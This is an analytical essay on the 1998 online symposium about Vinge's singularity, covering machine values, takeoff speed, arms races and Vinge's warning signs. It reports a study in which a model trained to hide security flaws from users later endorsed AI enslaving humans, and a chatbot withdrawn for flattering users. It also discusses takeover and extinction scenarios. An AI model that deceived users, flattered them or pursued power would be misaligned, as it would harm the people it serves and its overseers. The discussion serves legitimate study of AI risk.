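If the second term is always zero, people should act as if objective values exist, however unlikely that is. But the term isn't always zero, because even if nothing is objectively good, people still want to live, and a machine that killed them would take away something they cared about.

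The two men argued about this on the mailing list that December. Bostrom objected to the premise that nobody knows anything about objective morality. He wrote that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that people might similarly know it would be good for those now alive to survive. He thought that if postponing the singularity by a year would dramatically improve everyone's chances, they should wait. In September, Yudkowsky had argued against any delay because some generation would eventually have to choose between singularity and extinction.

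Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that building in moral values was "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, a machine that valued human survival might keep people alive for trillions of years, forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. Small errors in the original values might cancel out, but they might also build up. He gave imposed values a 1% chance of leading to something like paradise.

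Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence would be able to work out how people had meant their moral system to apply. Its makers therefore had to define a system that placed great value on human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He thought safeguards could reduce the danger of rigid definitions, for example a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule other laws by democratic decision. But when Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the makers got it wrong, Bostrom conceded that this might be the end of everyone.

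Yudkowsky was right that definitions are difficult, but his own proposal has the same problem. An AI that looks for correct answers to moral questions needs a standard of correctness, which its programmers have to supply, and a reason to act on the answers. In February 1999, Yudkowsky suggested that superintelligences would probably have no goal systems at all, since these were an accident of how human minds work. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means acting for a purpose, so an intelligent agent must have goals. Those goals need not involve feelings, since a cold but shrewd military commander can want to defeat the enemy without any emotion.

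Yudkowsky gave up his position over the next few years. In 2001 he published a long proposal for designing an AI that would be benevolent towards people, and in autobiographical essays in 2008 he described his earlier faith in intelligence as a serious error. On his website, he later asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. In 2025 he and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with current methods would have goals its makers never intended and would kill everyone. He still believes that imposing goals on a machine is dangerous, but no longer expects it to find better ones by itself.

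In a 2012 paper, Bostrom developed his side of the dispute into what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He had already told Yudkowsky in 1998 that he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked. A mind might recognise what is good without wanting to do it. Under the thesis, the park benches are possible, but how likely they are depends on how people build the machine.

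Some philosophers still defend a version of the view that Yudkowsky abandoned. They argue that programmers cannot write down any really complex goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals. Learning them would require reasoning about them, and these philosophers think that good reasoning about goals would tend to make the machine ethical. But a machine could learn people's goals without adopting them, as a con artist does. Whether it adopted them would depend on how its makers had set up the learning.

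Recent AI systems do learn much of their behaviour, and developers get only some of what they intend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company blamed this partly on a new training signal based on users' approval of its answers. In experiments reported in February 2025, and more fully in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant slips security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long description of the values it wants its Claude models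 to have, and acknowledged that imperfect training could still produce a version with harmful values. In ordinary use these systems mostly behave as their makers want, which is more than Yudkowsky's comment would suggest. But Bostrom's forecast depends on a machine having the intended values even in situations that nobody tested.

### Niches that the machines might not want

Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would become a Dominant AI, even if people built them soon. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, or be able to, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for President.

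His main example was bacteria. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, because they mostly occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might similarly want to dominate some niche that people hardly use, a possibility Nielsen called Limited AI. People would remain in charge of many parts of life, which would be no more or less predictable than before. They might even use the machines, as they have used the *Penicillium* fungus, though he added that the fungus could also be said to have used them.

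Vinge found this plausible and agreed that "[b]acteria really are undominated". He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He also mentioned Hans Moravec's scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth while hard competition prevails everywhere else. But he cautioned that even if the greatest minds left, "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck in the places where people live, and these could still easily outwit any human.

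Feynman is a weak precedent for a world with many superintelligences, because only one of them has to want power. If there are a hundred, and each independently has a 99% chance of being uninterested in power, the chance that all of them are uninterested is only 37%.

The comparison with bacteria is more interesting, but bacteria survive alongside people mainly because they are tiny, hardy and extremely numerous. People kill them wherever they get in the way, as on surgical instruments, but have never been able to eliminate them. Large animals, which need land that people also want, have done much worse, and humans are more like them than like bacteria in this respect.

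Limited AI also depends on what the machines value. A mind that wants to prove theorems on a neutron star might leave the Earth alone, at least once it got there, but one that wants as many park benches as possible would have a use for every niche, even inconvenient ones. Nielsen's objection therefore counts against the track hypothesis only if the machines' goals are limited, which depends partly on whether their makers succeed in giving them the intended values.

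### Sandberg on who gets ahead

Sandberg asked whether one group of people could use new technology to leave everyone else behind. A group that adopts a useful technology early is more likely to get the next one early, and it can afford more scientists and engineers. He noted that many researchers in developing countries could not afford the important journals in their fields and had trouble publishing in them. If new technology appears faster than knowledge spreads, these advantages accumulate and the gaps between groups widen.

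Several forces work in the other direction. People trade, and someone who sells information still has it. An advanced group can gain by specialising in what it does best and buying the rest, even from people who are worse at everything. Teaching those people also makes them better customers. Scientists publish their results, so someone who has contributed nothing can still learn from the whole community. Successful products also spread. In the 1980s, when almost only the rich had mobile phones, Swedes nicknamed the phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 it no longer carried status. Sandberg thought new technologies were spreading faster than older ones had.

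He insisted on comparing the speed at which technology spreads with the speed at which new technology appears. In a simple model of why this matters, the leaders' technology grows at a continuous rate *g*, and followers learn from them, closing the gap at a rate *d* in proportion to its size. The ratio of the leaders' level to the followers' eventually settles at 1 + *g*/*d*. With growth of 3% a year and a learning rate of 10%, the leaders are 1.3 times as advanced. If growth rises to 100% and the learning rate stays the same, they are 11 times as advanced. If learning speeds up as much as growth does, the ratio stays at 1.3. Faster progress therefore doesn't have to increase inequality, but it will if people's ability to learn from one another fails to keep up.

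Vinge expected geography to matter less. In his reply, he imagined a "third world" scattered across the world, perhaps even city block by city block, and thought this would cause acute social strains.

Trade is less reassuring if the advanced group consists of machines. Specialisation ensures that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side earns enough to live on. If a field produces more as a site for a power station than as a farm, the farmer's work may be worth less than the land needed to feed him.

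Sandberg also argued that the growth of knowledge makes it hard for a small group to get far ahead. As knowledge accumulates, people have to specialise, and a development project needs specialists from more and more fields. A small group that hired them all would no longer be small. He thought one of the most interesting questions was how large a group has to be to continue developing indefinitely without outside help, and guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

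This is a good argument about people, but it might not apply to software. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom pointed out that one AI might copy a skill from another without training. A single company with enough computers could then have as many specialists as a small nation, and none of them would take the company's secrets to a competitor.

The sociologist Steve Fuller later raised an objection closer to Sandberg's emphasis on diffusion. He thought futurologists wrongly assumed that the people at the forefront drive history, and he wanted reasons to believe that ordinary middle-class people would have superintelligent computers. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom replied that the effects could be large even if only a few people had access at first, because the machines' inventions could spread without the machines. For instance, the machines might design self-copying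 molecular assemblers that made cheap products for everyone. But the people who controlled the machines would still decide which inventions to release.

### What a dominant technology would need

Some people discussing the singularity assumed that the first owner of a superintelligence or of nanotechnology would have practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg called this a "dominant technology" and set out four conditions for it. He concluded that nuclear weapons had not been one. The United States had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949 but could not control their development worldwide. The nuclear powers eventually discouraged other countries from acquiring them, but no single country came to dominate.

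| Sandberg's condition | The American monopoly |
|---|---|
| No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration | Soviet spies infiltrated the bomb project |
| The owner is far enough ahead to prevent any similar or competing technology | The lead lasted four years and did not prevent a Soviet bomb |
| The owner can detect rival projects | American aircraft found fallout from the first Soviet test only after the explosion |
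| The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally | President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the monopoly |

Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were also unlikely to meet the conditions. He expected plenty of earlier research, several competing groups and early prototypes, so the first owner would not be far ahead.

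He was probably right about the competing groups, but nuclear weapons are an imperfect test. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might find hidden laboratories and help design a better version of itself, so having one could help its owner meet the first three conditions. The size of a lead also depends on how fast the leader is improving. A six-month lead is small if capability doubles every two years, but very large if it doubles every week.

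### One agent or many

Bostrom suspected there might not be several independent competing agents after the singularity, though he gave no reason in his comment. He thought that if there were, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour.

Bostrom was calling the alternative a "singleton" by that autumn. In a message of 22 November, he admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition, but said that a singleton need not be a single mind (Bostrom 1998). It could contain many independent minds, including human ones, as long as the world as a whole avoided waste. As a counterexample, he cited a paper by Hanson in which colonists race one another through space and burn up the resources they find. A singleton could have almost any goal, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

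On this definition, Sandberg and Bostrom could both be right. Even if no technology lets one group dominate the rest, the groups might form a singleton by agreeing on common rules and setting up an institution strong enough to enforce them. The track hypothesis could still apply, but the prevailing values would be a compromise, so a forecaster would have to predict the negotiations as well as the values of the people who built the machines.

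Hanson's colonists show what could happen without such an agreement. Those who spend everything on speed claim the most territory, so others have to do the same or lose. The fastest travellers might take the territory even if every colonist would have preferred a universe full of pleasure. A forecaster would then learn more from studying the competition than anyone's values.

### Vinge's arms race

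Vinge agreed with Sandberg that wars and other disasters would probably have little lasting effect on technological progress. He named a hard takeoff during an arms race as one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both take very big chances. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

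Even if Sandberg is right that no technology is likely to be dominant, people would still be in danger if both governments believed that this one was.

A numerical example shows why they might take such chances. Suppose that the first machine decides the future, and that it has a 50% chance of having the values its makers intended, or 90% if they stop to check it. A state that skips the checks always beats one that doesn't, and otherwise each finishes first half the time. These are a state's chances of getting a future with its own values:

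| | Rival checks | Rival skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **State checks** | 45% | 0% |
| **State skips the checks** | 50% | 25% |

Each state has a better chance of making its own values prevail if it skips, whatever the other does. But if both skip, each state's chance falls from 45% to 25%, and the chance that the future follows nobody's values rises from 10% to 50%.

The table assumes that each side considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction. If each side valued a rival's victory even a fifth as much as its own, neither would gain by skipping the checks first, though each would still skip them if it expected the other to. Spying could therefore make both sides safer if it showed that the rival was still checking. If it showed only that the rival had nearly finished, it would bring on the final hours that Vinge described.

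## Vinge's scenario without a singularity, and the signs he named

Vinge's arms race, like nearly everything else in the exchange, assumed that someone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. Few of the commentators had disputed this, so Vinge argued the doubters' case himself in his reply to More. He asked readers to imagine that it is 2050, none of the expected events has happened, and they have to write an essay on why it was obvious all along that such events could not happen. He was sure that most analysts in that position would say it had been obvious.

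Vinge took the possibility seriously, ranking it second among the futures he listed in a message to the mailing list, which Finney and colleagues include.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge thought the most likely barrier was one he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Under this rule, a software system's maximum effectiveness is proportional to the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness, by which he meant speed, bandwidth and memory. Each doubling of the hardware's effectiveness therefore adds the same amount to the software's maximum effectiveness.

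Suppose that hardware with a rating of 2²⁰, or about a million, supports software with an effectiveness of 20. Hardware a million times better has a rating of 2⁴⁰ and supports software with an effectiveness of 40. If the hardware rating doubles every two years, the software takes forty years to become twice as good. Another forty years would raise its effectiveness to 60, an improvement of only 50%.

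Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had given no measure of a software system's effectiveness, and he expected the analysts of 2050 to produce a better version. The arithmetic also depends on the unit used to measure the hardware. If the unit is about a thousand times larger, the same two machines have ratings of 2¹⁰ and 2³⁰, and the software becomes three times as effective instead of twice as effective.

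The Counterpoint would make a runaway much less likely. In Yudkowsky's calculation, researchers who run on the computers they design reach infinite speed in four years. Suppose instead that their pace is proportional to the effectiveness of their software, which starts at 20 and gains 1 with each doubling of the hardware. The first hardware doubling takes two years, and later ones take less time as the software improves. Effectiveness then doubles about every 28 years, which is exponential growth but too slow to call an explosion.

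In the scenario, people repeatedly try and fail to build large, complex systems. Vinge imagined the analysts of 2050 treating the year 2000 problem, in which old programs stored years as two digits, as the first famous example of serious distributed computing being "nibbled to death by rats". Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. The repairs showed that people could coordinate a huge software project when they had a fixed deadline, though the goal was to keep old systems working rather than to build a more capable one.

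### What capability measurements show

Modern AI somewhat supports the Counterpoint, which is surprising. Cunningham and colleagues reported a logarithmic relationship between training computation and the ability of AI models, which is the relationship Vinge described, but it has accompanied rapid progress rather than a long series of failures.

One reason is that companies have increased computing power much faster than Moore's law alone would allow, by buying more chips as well as better ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes about nine years rather than forty. Companies can't keep this up indefinitely, because the cost of each training run would eventually exceed what anyone could pay.

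Another reason is that equal steps on a test score may not be equally valuable. METR instead measures the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It grew almost as fast as computing power, which was doubling every five or six months. Under the Counterpoint, each doubling of computing power would have added a fixed number of minutes.

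METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and a system that fails half the time is not ready to work alone. Better training methods also contributed to the growth. But the most serious problem with using these figures against Vinge's rule is that the rule concerns the *maximum possible* effectiveness of software. If the software of 2019 was far below its limit, it could improve quickly for years before the limit mattered. So we can't tell from either measurement whether the Counterpoint is true, though software would now hardly improve only if some new obstacle arose.

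### The four signs

Vinge thought that comparing scenarios was useful because it gave people symptoms to watch for. His replies to More and Sandberg contain four:

| Sign | Where it points | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large software projects keep failing | No singularity | Present |
| Biology-like methods replace deterministic software engineering | Singularity | Present in AI, but not in most other software |
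| The most effective research groups no longer lack skilled people | Singularity | Absent |
| Technology causes lasting unemployment | Singularity | Not established |

A sign is strong evidence for one scenario over another only if it is much more likely in that scenario. Software failures have continued. In 2005 the FBI abandoned a case-management system on which it had spent about $170 million, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. But these failures are weak evidence against a singularity, because Vinge expected some such disasters even on the way to one. If the chance of seeing them is 95% without a singularity and 90% with one, someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of no singularity only to about 51%.

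Vinge thought the methods programmers used were a better guide. If people still saw building systems as software engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful hardware began to run on non-deterministic, biological approaches, the singularity was probably coming. In that case, he wrote, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal or biological terms within ten or fifteen years (by 2008 or 2013).

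This was a good forecast. In 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and trained networks have since become the dominant method in AI. Programmers adjust a network's internal numbers over many examples until it performs well, instead of writing the rules it follows, so they then have to study it to find out how it works. Researchers at Anthropic called their 2025 study of one model *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

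Strictly speaking, a network is deterministic because it performs a fixed calculation, although chatbots usually add some randomness when they choose words. Vinge seems to have been more concerned with whether anyone could specify a system's behaviour in advance. He expected people to accept "animal unpredictability" even where lives were at stake, because he thought a biological approach would be more reliable for very large systems. He noted that people had trusted animals such as Lassie before. People now accept such unpredictability in Waymo's driverless taxis, which use trained networks to recognise pedestrians. Aircraft controls still mostly rely on conventional software that engineers can check line by line.

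AI has also changed how people produce conventional software. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and Anthropic later put its own figure at 80%. Each company chose what to count, so the two figures don't form a trend. Vinge did not quite foresee that an unpredictable system would write code that is often an ordinary program, which people can test and review as usual.

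The shift to trained networks is strong evidence against one kind of failure, in which nobody gets beyond writing rules by hand. It is weaker evidence that superhuman intelligence will follow, because a trained system could also reach a limit, for instance by running out of useful training examples.

Vinge took his third sign from Sandberg's comment, which described how growth depends on a supply of scientists, engineers and businesspeople. Vinge wrote that if the singularity was really developing, the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of such people. So far, they still suffer these shortages. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if he exaggerated, the fierce competition for these staff shows that they are hard to replace.

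AI might also move the shortage instead of ending it. A laboratory with unlimited programming help could still be short of people who can choose a promising question or recognise a misleading result. If the shortage disappeared at every stage of research while the work was speeding up, that would be strong evidence for Vinge's prediction. A collapse in funding would also end the shortage, but it would slow the work down. This sign would probably appear late, when machines could already do most of what researchers do.

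The fourth sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", which Vinge had raised in his 1993 essay. He excluded cases where jobs moved to new sectors. The evidence does not show this yet. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This may be an early effect of AI, since beginners often do the routine tasks that it handles best. But a gap between occupations does not show how many of the missing workers are unemployed rather than working elsewhere.

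Economists also disagree about the cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which hurt many of the same young workers. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier changes in technology. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment either.

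Even widespread unemployment would not perfectly distinguish the scenarios. Machines could take over most office work without being more intelligent than people, as long as they were cheap and competent. A research group might also build a superhuman mind while almost everyone else still had a job. And it would take years to confirm that unemployment was lasting, because every recession causes job losses that are later reversed.

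Vinge also questioned the common argument that investment in technology will stop when it no longer gives an economic return. During a slide into the singularity, he wrote, anyone making this argument would have to ask "just who (or what)" was getting the return. If machines did most of the work and their owners spent the proceeds on more machines, investment could continue even while displaced workers had less to spend.

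### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge returned several times to the possibility that the singularity would not happen. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computing professionals to prepare for several credible futures instead of betting on one. In a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", the Counterpoint holds and hardware levels off. Programmers can either dig through old code for something usable or reinvent it. In the other scenario, programming becomes more like training or teaching, and software wastes far more computing power than even the most extravagant programmers of 2005 did. Training large AI models, which uses a lot of electricity, resembles this second scenario.

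Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how the singularity could fail to happen. In his scenario, software projects that try to exploit better hardware fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers then stop demanding more advanced hardware, manufacturers slow their improvements, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials stagnates because it depended on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving, which leaves people with superb entertainment and very large databases that no software can properly exploit. People call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and by 2040 elderly nerds are wandering around old people's homes asking where the singularity is.

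Demand for hardware is a useful addition to the 1998 signs because sales are much easier to measure than software quality. That demand has risen sharply rather than fallen. Yearly revenue at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025. Companies have also found a use for very large collections of text, in training language models. Demand could still collapse if buyers decided that AI was not worth its cost, and Vinge's mechanism would then begin later than he imagined.

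Vinge did not find a failed singularity reassuring, because war and environmental damage would still threaten people. He described three long-run possibilities. One was a return to the nuclear confrontation of the Cold War. Another was a golden age like Stent's, in which a smaller population enjoys a high standard of living and has thousands of years to catch up on discoveries it had missed. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and people rebuild it each time. He thought this much more plausible than the golden age.

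Vinge's main worry was that people have only one civilisation to learn from, so they cannot know which dangers are survivable. Doctors learned about heart disease by following thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades. Vinge hoped that people could eventually learn in a similar way by comparing the histories of self-sufficient settlements in space, and he wanted governments to make launches at least ten times cheaper first. He also recommended research into longer lives, since someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to plan that far ahead. But he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

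The following year, *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) repeated that Vinge would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He thought that hardware would keep improving as long as programmers could exploit it, the reverse of the mechanism he described in 2007. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), which summarises views from the same magazine issue, reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity and that Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic.

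The 2008 essay also makes the signs look less dependable. Vinge thought that if people, networks and databases together became a superhuman being, observers might still argue about whether the singularity had happened. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he also imagined a sudden singularity, in which a research group's experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. Research staff might be scarce and unemployment low until that day, so the absence of his third and fourth signs is better evidence against a gradual approach to the singularity than against a sudden one.

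Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that his schedule still stood. He expected the next few years of work on driverless cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting", and thought AI researchers would eventually achieve everything the optimists had hoped for. If they failed, he thought the problems they could not solve would be revelations.

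## Fast or slow: where each participant stood

In the symposium, "fast" and "slow" could describe two intervals. The first is the time from a machine of roughly human ability to one far beyond it. The second is the time the superintelligence then needs to transform the world. A program might improve itself to superintelligence over a weekend, then wait thirty years while people built the factories it needed. Or researchers might take a century to get from human-level machines to superintelligent ones, which then rebuilt the world in a month. Max More raised a separate objection to each interval, but most of the other participants spoke of a single transition.

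### Porter's scenario matrix

To sort out such differences, Mitchell Porter proposed collecting every scenario, including those without a singularity, and listing the questions on which they disagree. Each question becomes one axis of a matrix, and each cell is a possible set of answers. An empty cell is a scenario that nobody has developed. Vinge liked the idea but noted that some scenario work benefits from concentrating on three or four cases and a few wild cards. A full matrix grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells.

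Speed needs only two axes. These are the positions that Vinge and the thirteen commentators took:

| Participant | From human level to far beyond it | From there to a transformed world | Dates given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | "Soon" | Perhaps a month or two, or a day or two | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Benford | No position | Most people take no part | None |
| Bostrom | Under a day, for uploads with nanotechnology | Days with nanotechnology, longer without | Nanotechnology by 2050 |
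| Brin | No position | No position | None |
| Broderick | No position | Gradual at first, then faster than people can foresee | About 2050, perhaps 2020 |
| Chislenko | Slow, unless designs can evolve automatically | Bursts in many fields, with no single break | None |
| Hanson | Doubts a runaway, but gives no length | Spurts of growth | Very fast growth perhaps around 2150 |
| McCluskey | No position | An S-shaped curve, not a jump | None |
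| More | Years, decades or centuries | Longer than a few years | None |
| Nielsen | No position | No position | Machines beyond the human level within a few decades, assumed for argument |
| Porter | No position | No position | None |
| Sandberg | No position | Faster growth, with no small group far ahead | Acceleration for at least a few decades |
| Sullivan | Exponential, not explosive | Possibly overwhelming, but not inevitable | None |
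| Yudkowsky | Possibly a fraction of a second | Between one hour and one year | A target of 2005, within Vinge's range |

Only Vinge, Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky gave a length of time for either interval. Porter answered by coin toss in a joke message, which Finney and colleagues include. The results were a "big win" for the first uploads or human-level AIs, and change that would accelerate forever.

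Bostrom's figure for the first interval comes from an argument he sent to the list on 8 September. He assumed that general assemblers would arrive in the first half of the twenty-first century and make uploading possible. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. An upload running on it would experience more than 2,000 years in a day. Bostrom argued that the uploads would almost certainly design better computers in that time, and that they could test their designs without waiting for people because they would control a molecular laboratory. All this could happen in less than 24 hours. Nearly all the speed comes from the assembler, because without one the uploads would spend most of their 2,000 years waiting for someone to build the next computer.

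Hardly anyone considered a slow first interval followed by a fast second one. By Porter's method, this scenario is worth developing, and it isn't far-fetched. If machines stayed near the human level for fifty years, people might fill the world with robots and automated factories. A superintelligence that appeared after that would find most of the equipment it needed already running.

### Vinge's three outcomes and his bets

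Vinge had a simpler classification. In his message of 16 September, Vinge listed three possibilities for planning purposes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He then ranked more specific scenarios from most to least likely, though he called betting on them "really foolish":

1. A very hard takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems, in which huge numbers of small devices compute together.
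2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. (This is the outcome that Murphy's Counterpoint would explain.)
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the superorganism of people and machines.

He left the next place blank.

Vinge's first scenario extends an idea from his 1993 essay, in which networks reach into everyday devices until "our artifacts as a whole" seem to wake up. Metaman came from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock, whom Hanson had invited to the symposium but who did not contribute. Vinge expected Metaman's takeoff to be very gentle. He thought amplification might be slow to develop but explosive once it happened, and that it could also surprise people by emerging from research that seemed irrelevant to them.

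A single AI built in a laboratory does not appear in these places, although Vinge saw a "high possibility" that such an AI would bring a hard takeoff. But Hanson's self-improving engineer and More's first objection both concerned such an AI. That scenario is also closer to what has happened since, because the most capable systems have come from a few companies' data centres, not from networks of small devices.

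Vinge gave no probabilities, so the ranking is weak evidence of how confident he was about speed. Suppose he had given 30% to the distributed takeoff, 25% to failure, and 15% each to amplification, Metaman, and all other outcomes combined. He would then have ranked the distributed takeoff first while thinking it probably wouldn't happen.

Vinge thought a fast transition was more likely, but in his reply to More he wrote that he hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He gave no reason there, but a slow transition would let people notice and correct mistakes before the machines were too powerful to stop.

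### Yudkowsky's timetable

Yudkowsky gave more figures than anyone else, and they can look contradictory because they describe different stages. In his formal comment, he divided the singularity into a slow "Horizon" and a fast "Transcend". The Horizon begins with the first transhuman, a mind above the human level in at least one area. Technology and intelligence then improve each other, which could go on for a generation. Eventually the transhumans write a "seed" AI, a program that can improve itself, and this starts the Transcend. He thought the Transcend could take a fraction of a second, even from a seed far below the human level.

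The Horizon comes close to the neglected combination of a slow first interval and a fast second one, but Yudkowsky did not expect events to unfold that way. On 12 September he told Finney that surgery to enhance intelligence needs years of preparation and has to begin in infancy to be truly effective. He expected AI to come first.

Yudkowsky also thought a quick singularity through AI was safer, the reverse of Vinge's view, because it would avoid the dangers of a long Horizon. He expected that during such a period societies would break down and the threat of war with nanotechnology would make nuclear annihilation "look sane". Each man was right about a different risk, since a slow transition gives people more time to correct a badly designed mind but also more time to attack one another with whatever the better minds invent. Which risk matters more depends partly on how likely the first superintelligence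 is to be benevolent, and in 1998 Yudkowsky assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would do what was right.

Yudkowsky's position was also less extreme than "a fraction of a second" suggests. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he called More's doubt about the first interval the best objection anyone had raised. He expected a seed AI to get stuck until it understood its own architecture, then to "snap" upwards past the human level. The time it spent stuck would depend on its hardware and how efficiently it used that hardware.

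Yudkowsky described two cases. In the first, programmers are so clumsy that their seed AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power to work at all. Once it learns to use that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old level of intelligence takes up only 1% of the machine, and it can use the rest to improve further. In the second, the programmers are very efficient, and the seed AI matches a person with a tenth of the brain's power. With no spare capacity, it might remain at the human level for years, through two or three further doublings of hardware, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

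Two or three doublings would take three to six years at the rates people then assumed, so ten years allows for some delay. But this works only if computing power is what the machine lacks. If it lacks ideas, as More suspected, more hardware might not help. Yudkowsky granted that human intelligence might mark a universal bottleneck but saw no argument that limits above it would be sharp and permanent.

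On 18 September he estimated how long he would need to build an AI with transhuman scientific ability. Given computing power equal to a brain's and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have one running within five years. The singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later", he wrote in the message, which Finney and colleagues reproduce. With much less computing power, he thought he would need a substantial fraction of the Internet and perhaps ten years. He concluded that humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996.

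The range for the last stage is very wide, since a year is nearly 9,000 hours. Yudkowsky based it on what he called an amateur's grasp of how fast machines could build things. He was more confident about the five years, which depended on his own field. Nobody gave him the project. Companies have since combined computing on this scale with budgets larger than the bomb project's, but their progress doesn't test his estimate because they used trained neural networks instead of his design.

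### The gradualists

The people who expected slower change had less in common than the table suggests. More's range for the first interval runs from years to centuries, and the fast end of that range overlaps with the slow end of Yudkowsky's. If superintelligence arrived eight years after human-level AI, an observer could not tell which of them had been right without knowing whether progress had been steady or had stalled and then leapt.

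Chislenko expected periods of very fast growth in many fields at different times, with no single point at which everything changed. If he was right, the transition has no single starting point from which to time it. Unaugmented people would fall behind, though large research organisations might understand the whole system better than anyone had before. The transition might therefore seem abrupt to an individual but not to an institution.

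Hanson was the most careful about what he denied. In his growth paper, he had allowed that very fast growth might come within about a century and a half. When John Clark wrote that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could transform the world in days, Hanson replied that he did not necessarily disagree, if "could" meant a chance of more than one in a thousand. He mainly objected that the arguments were weak even by the ordinary standards of other subjects.

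He illustrated this with another of Clark's ideas. Clark suggested that biologists might suddenly learn a high-level genetic language in which they could simply order a bigger brain. He thought this might change the world beyond recognition within twenty years. Hanson accepted the discovery for the sake of argument and objected only to the date:

- It would take twenty years to see how redesigned children turned out as adults.
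- Nobody would even try a radically different design for at least ten years, and many countries would probably forbid it.
- Parents would have good reason to choose bodies that fitted existing cars and doorways.

Hanson wrote that the world would still be recognisable even if, after twenty years, a tenth of the population had better eyesight and bigger brains. He thought Clark had explained the science carefully but asserted the social result without arguing for it, and that something about the social side of the future made careful people sloppy.

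This argument about the second interval is good if the new minds have to grow up, but much weaker if they are machines, because a company can copy a successful program the same day.

### Who owed an argument

On 7 September, Hanson contrasted the few years in which Vinge expected the change with the billion years over which most people would accept it. He wrote that Vinge's openness to a slower transition showed that he was reasonable, but did not replace an analysis of the faster one.

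The contrast exaggerates their disagreement. Hanson chose a billion years because almost nobody would object to it, but many people who accepted that figure might also have accepted a thousand years, or two hundred. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who accepted the change over a million years but not sooner was choosing a speed they felt comfortable with. That may be true of some people, but it is not an argument for a particular speed, which Vinge's forecast needed.

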